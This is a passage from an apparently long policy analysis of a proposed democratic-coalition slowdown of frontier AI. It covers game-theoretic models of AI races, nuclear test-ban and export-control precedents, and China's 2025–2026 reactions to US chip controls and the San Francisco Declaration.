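Anthropic argues that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Fist and colleagues recommend extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. A country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from limits on both sides, and the democracies could offer it chips or other benefits in return for accepting them.

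But the same advantage makes a deal less attractive to the country that is ahead, and it could alarm the one behind. China could see a large American lead as a sign that it had little time left to act. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people.

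China would have less reason to strike if it expected the United States to use its advantage to seek a mutual slowdown. Amodei's June essay would not reassure Beijing, because he wrote that the coalition would help democracies "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. Evidence of how China has responded to exclusion matters more than the essay's wording.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could make room for negotiation. But he also fears that AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right about the danger, the democracies would have to negotiate long before they had the leverage he wants.

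The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance cannot stop at the coalition's border. It proposes a UN process on verification before the next major leap in capability. This is compatible with his plan, since the steps can overlap. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its existing dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines. Neither proposal requires the democracies to finish coordinating among themselves first.

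### Who gains from the plan

Some critics think the plan would protect the companies already in front. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think anyone can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He observes that Amodei has not delayed the share sale despite his concern. The New Indian Express connects the plan to the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

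A similar suspicion applies to warnings about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the Chinese threat to seek government contracts and resist regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Amodei, by contrast, cites China while asking for more regulation.

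The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Chip controls and measures against distillation would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. An agreed slowdown could also preserve the current ranking of companies, and Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." But a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leading companies most. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as saying that US states should still be able to pass stricter laws and that companies that obey federal rules should still be open to lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

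Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to let someone else set the rules and choose the evaluators. It is not evidence about whether a slowdown would reduce the risk or how large the lead over China is.

### If only some of the premises hold

The argument for a modest slowdown needs fewer premises than the argument for the whole plan. If the United States has time to spare and can check its own companies, it has a case for slowing down for some months under domestic law. That case does not depend on whether a Chinese lead would mean domination or whether a larger lead would help in negotiations. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

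If export controls fail, the United States can still slow down, but it will have less time and should negotiate sooner. If a larger lead would alarm China more than persuade it, the democracies should still slow down, but they should be wary of trying to get further ahead first. If an authoritarian lead is less dangerous than Amodei thinks, the democracies can slow down more than he allows.

Even if all five premises hold, the Chinese program would still be running. The democracies would have made their own systems safer and might still be ahead, but a Chinese developer could lose control of its AI later. In the version of Gan's model where each country's program stays dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff, a pause by the leader alone achieves little unless the follower adopts some of the leader's safety advances. On that assumption, the democracies would need to share their safety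 research with China while withholding chips, and use the time gained to bring China into an agreement.

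## What models of technology races predict for an excluded power

Amodei expects a larger American lead to help bring China into an agreement, while some critics expect it to make China race harder. The critics claim that excluding a major power causes it to develop AI faster or less safely than it would if the others included it or left it alone. Any member that keeps its promises will move more slowly than it would outside the agreement, so comparing exclusion with membership is a poor test of provocation. Showing that exclusion provokes a country requires comparing its behavior when excluded with what it would do if left alone, with no agreement against it and no restrictions on its chips.

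Exclusion could affect how fast a country develops AI, how careful it is, and how willing it is to join the agreement later. Slowing a country down need not make it more careful or more willing to join. A country that cannot buy chips might develop AI more slowly, but skip safety tests to make up time and refuse to join on any terms.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But the paper argues that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way takes hold. The argument concerns an American attempt to win the race, so it applies to a slowdown among democracies only if Beijing sees the slowdown as part of that attempt.

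### How competition reduces care

In the best-known models of technology races, teams choose how much care to take, but their speed is fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions reduce performance, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

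A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When the parameter μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *e* is enmity, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk in those cases gives an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(2*e*). If μ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If μ is still 1 but enmity is 0.5,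 both choose complete safety.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | μ = 1, *e* = 1 | μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | μ = 2, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because teams can see when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but when everyone's capability is known, the leader also takes risks if the runner-up is close.

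Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too. With *n* teams that know nothing, the safety level is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams and building trust between them. A coalition of democracies could do the first while damaging the second. They did not model rival blocs, so applying their formulas to one is an inference. Suppose three racers have an enmity of 0.6, μ is 1, and two of them merge:

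| What the racers know | Three racers, *e* = 0.6 | Two blocs, *e* = 0.6 | Two blocs, *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 44% | 17% | 44% |
| Only their own | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 48% | 63% |

Merging helps if enmity stays the same. If enmity rises by half, the benefit entirely or almost entirely disappears, and the merger makes matters worse when everyone's capability is known. Average enmity would probably rise even if no government changed its attitude, because allies merge first, which leaves only the most hostile pair. However, the formulas give the merged bloc no extra capability, and a bloc that was far ahead could take more care than these figures suggest.

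The same payoffs also imply how an outsider would respond to restraint, a case that Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate. In the two-team example with a 50% chance of disaster, suppose one team commits to complete safety and the other believes it. The other team's best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can now win while taking fewer risks. The chance of disaster falls to about 12%.

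The restrained team loses two races out of three, but its chance of winning with an AI that works rises from 25% to 33%. But once the outsider has become more careful, the restrained team would gain by secretly cutting corners, so the outsider needs some reason to believe that the restraint will last.

### When the leader slows and the laggard does not

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over multiple periods, which gives a laggard time to catch up, unlike a single contest. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, and in each period they may advance by a level. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe and certain to work. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is the level of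 enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1. Enmity is always below 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up. A laggard that is both very hostile and fairly capable deploys a system it does not yet understand, because it has little other chance of winning.

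A simplified version shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −*e*, where *e* is its enmity. If it deploys now, it ends the contest with probability *q*, which includes a probability δ of causing a disaster. Deploying is then worth −δ − (1 − *q*)*e*, so the laggard deploys if *eq* is greater than δ. At a disaster risk of 11%, a value from one of the paper's examples, a laggard with a 50% chance of ending the contest deploys if its enmity is above 0.22. If the chance is only 20%, its enmity has to be above 0.55.

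The effect of a slowdown by the leader depends on which kind of laggard it faces. Stafford and colleagues hold the speed of research fixed, so this is also an inference. A slower leader gives the laggard more time to catch up. If the laggard was about to gamble, the extra time makes the race safer, because it can wait and deploy something it understands. If it was already waiting, catching up may lead it to deploy, which raises the danger. Greater enmity never reduces the danger in this model, so an agreement that makes the outsider more hostile can only leave the risk unchanged or increase it.

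In the model, giving an outsider safety research can also be harmful, because a modest improvement in safety can lead a state to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, if the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is behind. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, although a large enough reduction would still help. At high enmity, states may already be deploying dangerous systems, so even modest improvements are more likely to help.

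Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the Armstrong model. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance is almost certain to win it. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both states are more careful.

If the race is completely decisive and both states know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. If it slowed down until its lead was 0.45 and then resumed racing, its safety level would be 0.5. A leader that uses up its lead on a slowdown may therefore have to be less careful afterward, unless it has learned enough in the meantime to make up for that. In a less decisive race, the smaller lead would matter less.

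Exclusion would probably also leave each side knowing less about the other. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulated example, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities if decisiveness is below 6 on their scale, and safer not knowing if it is higher. They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the 1950s missile race. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and built missiles quickly to catch up, but by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. An excluded country could make the same mistake about a coalition whose laboratories it cannot see.

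Since Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive near the end, openness would probably help most early on. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's program can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both are less cautious.

### The Manhattan trap

Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that they favor cooperation over racing.

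A decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the leading state finished its project. The leading state could avoid an attack if it kept the project secret, if the rival did not understand the stakes, or if the rival still hoped to win. Katzke and Futerman think such a large project is unlikely to stay secret. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and one that still hoped to win would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

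If AI would give a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat every army could destroy the state that built it. Gaining such an advantage before anyone else caught up would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end the democracy that Americans were racing to protect.

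Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. Their description implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected value of 10*p* and racing has an expected value of 1 + *p*, so restraint is better if *p* is above about 11%. Even very imperfect inspections could give a state enough confidence that its rival is holding back. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and the threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the other outcomes.

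In these models, a government that fears extinction could still decide to race. Suppose Washington thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that if it held back, there would be a 20% chance of China building one, which it considers equally bad. It would race. But if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, it would hold back. On this reasoning, American officials don't have to put humanity's survival above national survival to want an agreement.

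This is a much better argument for an agreement that includes China than for a slowdown among democracies. Amodei's plan could not convince Beijing that the democracies were holding back, because they would still build very powerful AI, only later and preferably ahead of China. If Beijing expected them to use that AI to gain military superiority, slower development would give China more time to negotiate, but also to attack.

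A government confident that it could control its own superintelligence would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons to think such confidence would be misplaced, but their model predicts restraint only if governments also think so.

### Whether a slowdown provokes or reassures

One argument against the provocation claim is that excluding a country cannot make it go faster if it is already using every chip and researcher it can get. Gan's model assumes such a follower, which slows down when the leader pauses because it has less to copy. A visible slowdown might also reassure the excluded country's planners, as in the calculation where one team's commitment to safety made the other more careful.

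It is hard to tell whether China could develop AI faster than it does now. If Rendall and colleagues are right that it is not racing, the government could still speed up development by merging laboratories, spending more, or moving chips from serving customers to training. But Chinese developers say they are short of compute, and the government cannot quickly obtain a large supply of advanced chips. Exclusion would therefore probably add less to China's speed in the first year or two than it could later, after China had built more chip factories. Laboratories can cancel safety tests immediately, however, so even a program already at full speed could become more dangerous if its managers grew more afraid of losing.

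A model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, helps with willingness to join. Two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. The choice depends mainly on how bad each state thinks that would be, compared with the value of winning safely. The formulas give the following thresholds if the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure what it takes to win:

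| Leader's chance of winning if both pause or both race | The laggard joins a pause if losing control is at least | The leader pauses even if the laggard races if losing control is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 8.9 times |
| 80% | 3.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 3.7 times | 1.0 times |

A larger lead makes it easier for the leader to pause alone and harder to persuade the laggard to join. A laggard that pauses when far behind gives up its only real chance of winning. If both states thought losing control was twice as bad as winning was good, and the leader had a 90% chance of winning, the leader would pause and the laggard would race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion." This result counts against the idea that a big lead alone will bring China to an agreement, though the model leaves out anything the leader might offer in return.

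*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one such offer, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The leader could also make losing less frightening. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, halving the winner's advantage lowers the laggard's threshold in the last row from 3.7 to 1.3. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore do more to win China's cooperation than a longer lead, while a promise to use AI for military superiority would make that cooperation less likely.

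Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research to signal cooperative intent. They note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. For AI, the value of the signal would have to outweigh the risk that sharing the research leads to a slightly safer system being deployed sooner.

If states combined a slowdown with chip controls, the slowdown would give China less reason to hurry, while the controls could slow its program and increase its hostility. The models show the direction of each effect but not which is larger, because nobody has measured Beijing's hostility or how much it thinks the winner would gain. A visible slowdown is likely to make Chinese leaders more careful if they believe they could live with an American victory, but if they expect the winner to dominate them, they have reason to treat it as a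 chance to catch up.

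## How excluded powers have responded in practice

No major power has yet had to respond to an AI slowdown that left it out. The closest evidence comes from nuclear agreements that some states did not join, and from China's response to American restrictions on AI chips. The nuclear cases have the advantage that their outcomes are known.

### The test ban without France and China

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The three had negotiated it without France or China, then opened it to every state. France and China refused to sign. De Gaulle declined Kennedy's offer to look for ways to make atmospheric tests unnecessary for France, and China called the treaty a fraud.

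| State | Signed the treaty | Last atmospheric test |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | September 1958 |
| United States | Yes | November 1962 |
| Soviet Union | Yes | December 1962 |
| France | No | September 1974 |
| China | No | October 1980 |

France carried out more than 40 atmospheric tests in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and exploded more than 20 in the atmosphere over the next 16 years. There is little sign that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty hurried either country. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and had chosen its Pacific site before the treaty existed, and China had been working on a bomb since 1955. An earlier Soviet refusal seems to have mattered more to China. In June 1959 the Soviet Union withheld a sample bomb it had promised, citing its test-ban talks with the West. Chinese officials named their bomb project 596 after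 the year and month of that refusal.

The treaty still constrained its members, and none of them tested in the atmosphere again. But it put them at little disadvantage. The superpowers were far ahead of both outsiders, any member could withdraw on three months' notice, and each superpower carried out more tests underground after 1963 than it had carried out in total before. A comparable AI agreement would limit the release of models but leave companies free to train them.

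France and China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973. China promised in 1986 not to resume atmospheric tests. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, which would ban all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. The 1963 treaty probably helped discredit atmospheric testing, but France took 11 years to stop and China took 17, and by then both had developed hydrogen bombs. With a lead of about seven months in AI, the United States could not slow down and wait that long for excluded states to do the same.

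### India and the nuclear suppliers

India's test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven supplier states began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its rules in 1978. In 1992 the group tightened them to require that countries without recognized nuclear-weapon status put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection before members would sell them reactors or fuel, but India would not agree to this.

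The restrictions hurt India's nuclear power program badly. Canada withdrew its help, and India had to finish a reactor in Rajasthan by itself, which took years longer than planned. The government had aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 but had less than 3,000, partly because it also lacked money. In 2008 Indian reactors were running at about half their capacity because of a uranium shortage.

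The weapons program needed much less material, and the restrictions did not stop it. India started up a larger plutonium-producing reactor in 1985 and tested five more devices in May 1998. The 24-year gap between its tests counts against the idea that exclusion made India race. But the other nuclear agreements may have influenced the timing of the 1998 tests. The comprehensive test ban could not take effect without India's ratification, so other governments were pressing India to sign, and some Indian strategists argued for testing before the pressure grew. Rivalry with Pakistan and the election of a nationalist government that had promised nuclear weapons also contributed.

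In 2008 the nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rule in return for inspections of its civilian facilities and a continued voluntary halt to testing. India kept its weapons. Frontier AI resembles India's power program more than its bomb program, because it needs a large and continuing supply of equipment. Export restrictions should therefore slow frontier AI development more than they slowed the Indian bomb, as long as large-scale training remains necessary.

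### What has happened to China's chips

The United States began broad restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. There is strong evidence that China has less compute than it would like. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American-designed chips were probably about 100 times as numerous. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for stricter controls.

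Together, his two figures imply that China's output is about 0.25% of America's. That is probably too low, since Anthropic's own policy paper put Huawei's output alone at 4% of Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside analysts gave higher estimates, partly because Huawei had stockpiled components made abroad.

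Foreign chips have therefore been at least as important to China as its own. Even if each of those 200,000 Huawei chips had matched an Nvidia H100, they would have provided less than a third as much computing power as the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Chips rented abroad would add to the foreign share.

DeepSeek shows how Chinese developers have kept up despite weaker hardware. It trained V3, the base for its R1 model, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington banned it a year later. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around the slower connections. *China Daily*, an English-language state newspaper, cites the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as evidence that the restrictions have failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters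 Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

The controls also seem to have made China try harder to replace American chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and he called the controls a failure. Huang, like Chhabra, is not a neutral source, because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales.

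In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If the Chinese government had only wanted the most compute as soon as possible, it would have let them buy it. The following month, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

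State spending has grown too. China's main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same percentage, it would have come to about 300 billion yuan, so a crude estimate is that the 2022 controls added 44 billion.

That estimate could easily be wrong. China raised the second round after Washington had cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019, so some of the earlier growth may also have been a response to American pressure. But the 2014 fund came before all of these restrictions, and the third round might have grown anyway as AI became more valuable.

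The same difficulty affects every attempt to measure what the controls did. They began less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so China has never had unrestricted access to chips during the present AI boom. The average seven-month lag that Epoch AI found covers only the years since 2023, when the controls were already in force. The controls also leaked and changed repeatedly, so the record shows the effect of partial denial. Chinese developers have also learned from American models, so a small gap between models is weak evidence that chips did not matter. Chhabra asked the senators where the United States would be without the controls, which is the right question, but nobody has the data to answer it.

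The two findings are compatible, because the controls reduce the compute available now, while the chip factories they encourage take years to build. China has shown much more determination than ability to replace American chips. Chhabra notes that it spent over $400 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, more than it spent on foreign oil. The shortage therefore probably matters more if a slowdown lasts a year or two, and self-reliance matters more if it lasts a decade.

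### Beijing's answer to the calls for pacing

Amodei's September essay reached Beijing during a separate dispute with Washington. On September 8, three US security agencies had accused Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was common practice and that American developers also used it on Chinese models (National Law Review, *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, 2026, which includes a translation of the statement). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but also said China was willing to hold intergovernmental talks on AI on an equal footing.

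Amodei published his essay on September 12. Two days later, asked about the essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he called for all parties to work together (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Guo was responding mainly to Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead, and he did not say whether China would accept a slower pace that applied equally to both countries.

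State media were harsher. *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called the essay a "Cold War playbook." It objected to the chip controls, the measures against distillation, and the tighter security to stop the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It objected most to the order of the steps. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial said Amodei wanted to strangle China's development first and negotiate a slowdown afterward. That exaggerates the sequence, since Amodei says his steps can overlap, but his plan does keep the controls in place throughout.

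The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI development worldwide, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The newspaper did not explain how, but one possibility is that Chinese developers would repeat mistakes that others have already learned to avoid.

*China Daily* compared the coordination among American companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global." But it said that treating AI as a zero-sum race made the risks harder to manage, and it supported cooperation where neither China nor the United States could handle the consequences alone. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts similarly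 argued that a country that won the race would still face the dangers of AI. Katzke and Futerman use much the same premise to argue for cooperation.

These newspapers follow the party line, but an editorial is a poor guide to what Chinese officials would accept in private. Beijing also had no offer from the US government to respond to. The proposal came from an American company, and Trump rejected a slowdown that same weekend.

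### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the closest thing so far to a club of states organized around the AI supply chain. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The department said at the time that it did not mean to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by June it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and that critics find it unfocused and too centered on the United States. Canada and Mexico are not members.

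On November 15, 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. 何 reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week. Dutch participation would matter most because ASML is based in the Netherlands.

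Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. The signatories agree that they share responsibility for protecting two things:

- Sensitive technologies, which include the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if "hostile actors" could gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, by acquiring them.
- Critical infrastructure, such as the ports, energy systems and communications networks on which those supply chains depend.

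They do not name China. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on subjects including supply chain cooperation, security and "pro-innovation policy frameworks." The declaration sets no penalties for members that fail to protect these technologies, and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. China's reaction therefore shows how it responds to exclusion, but not how it would respond to an exclusive group that was also slowing down.

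Members have not committed to avoiding China either. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Such a coalition could help enforce chip controls, but its members would probably be slow to cut AI ties with China just because Washington asked.

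### The export rule of the same week

The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to AI chips as the declaration appeared. It filed the rule on November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule extends American controls on chip sales to cover how the chips are used. A data center that already has American chips may need permission if it starts renting a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must obtain records of how a foreign data center checks who owns its customers. If the data center will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead.

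Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, The Vanguard USA reports, so the rule's full effect on Chinese access to compute will not be visible before mid-February 2027. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. A Chinese company could try to disguise model training as exempt work, and the data center would have to detect it.

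The rule also placed new restrictions on three of Washington's nine partners within a week of their signing the declaration. Singapore is among the five countries for which the department cited a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need a license, and that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the categories that make it easier to have their chips manufactured. A club that offers chips as a benefit of membership will find it harder to recruit states if members face some of the same restrictions as outsiders.

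The department also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. That rule would have required licenses to export the weights of some advanced models. A slowdown that depended on keeping American models away from outsiders would need a replacement.

### How China replied in November

On November 16, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and objected to "forming exclusive groupings," Tseng reported for *The Epoch Times*. The next day, Guo called the U.S. chip rule typical economic coercion that went against understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

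That evening, the Commerce Ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In China's account of the Shenzhen meeting with Trump two days later, Beijing called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

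China has sometimes retaliated quickly. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Both governments then shelved the measures as part of their trade truce. China had retaliated by putting pressure on supply chains, which could make Washington reconsider within weeks. Speeding up AI development would take much longer and put less immediate pressure on the United States.

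In July 2026 China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. The organization started with 29 members, and The Standard reports that it has since grown to 37. Its members include Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries on the American list of diversion risks. So far the organization and Pax Silica are not exclusive blocs, since Kazakhstan belongs to both, but the American rule may give states that host data centers another reason to work with China.

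### Would China have refused anyway?

Exclusion may have hardened China's position. Its officials and newspapers directed most of their anger at the chip controls and the idea that the US should negotiate from a larger lead, but they also offered talks on an equal footing. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests that the chip dispute could affect the two countries' planned dialogue on AI safety. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that such talks had probably become less likely, but she blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China and the infighting it revealed in Washington. Such infighting makes it hard to know whom to negotiate with, a problem that exclusion did not cause.

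On the other reading, China would have refused regardless. In 2017, five years before the broad chip controls, its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A country that is behind also has more to lose from stopping early, as Roussel and colleagues' model predicts. Chinese state media often treat speed as good in itself. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) complains that excluding China will "slow innovation," an effect that supporters of a slowdown might welcome. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* mocked Americans for debating whether to arbitrarily slow AI while China continued to progress.

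An offer of a joint slowdown without new chip controls would help distinguish the two readings, but Washington has never made one. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The available evidence suggests that American restrictions hardened China's chip policy, since Beijing now turns away some chips it could buy. The evidence on whether they changed China's view of a slowdown is much weaker. Beijing would probably have rejected Amodei's plan in September even without the dispute over distillation, because the plan involved continued chip controls and a larger American lead. That rejection is not good evidence of how Beijing would answer a proposal with equal limits.

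China's position could also change for reasons that have little to do with American policy. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that China's reaction in September probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent stance. He thinks it may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of potentially catastrophic risk in their own models. China's standards agency and internet regulator have already said that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware.

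The American experience gives some support to Singer's prediction, since company leaders there backed pacing after their own models caused serious incidents. But the same incidents did not persuade Trump, so alarmed companies may not be enough to change a government's policy. The Chinese government has more power to slow its companies quickly if it becomes alarmed, because it would not need a new law or an antitrust waiver. On November 23, *The New York Times* published an essay predicting that China would eventually panic about AI and clamp down on its developers, and *Global Times* dismissed the essay as fiction.

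Chinese companies would first have to notice the danger. By Anthropic's count, few of the leading ones had published safety evaluations as of 2025. Others may test their models privately, but a lab that tests little could learn that a model is dangerous only after releasing it. If the model is open-weight, the developer could not then take it back, because anyone can download and run a copy.

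## Using chips and trade to bring an outsider in

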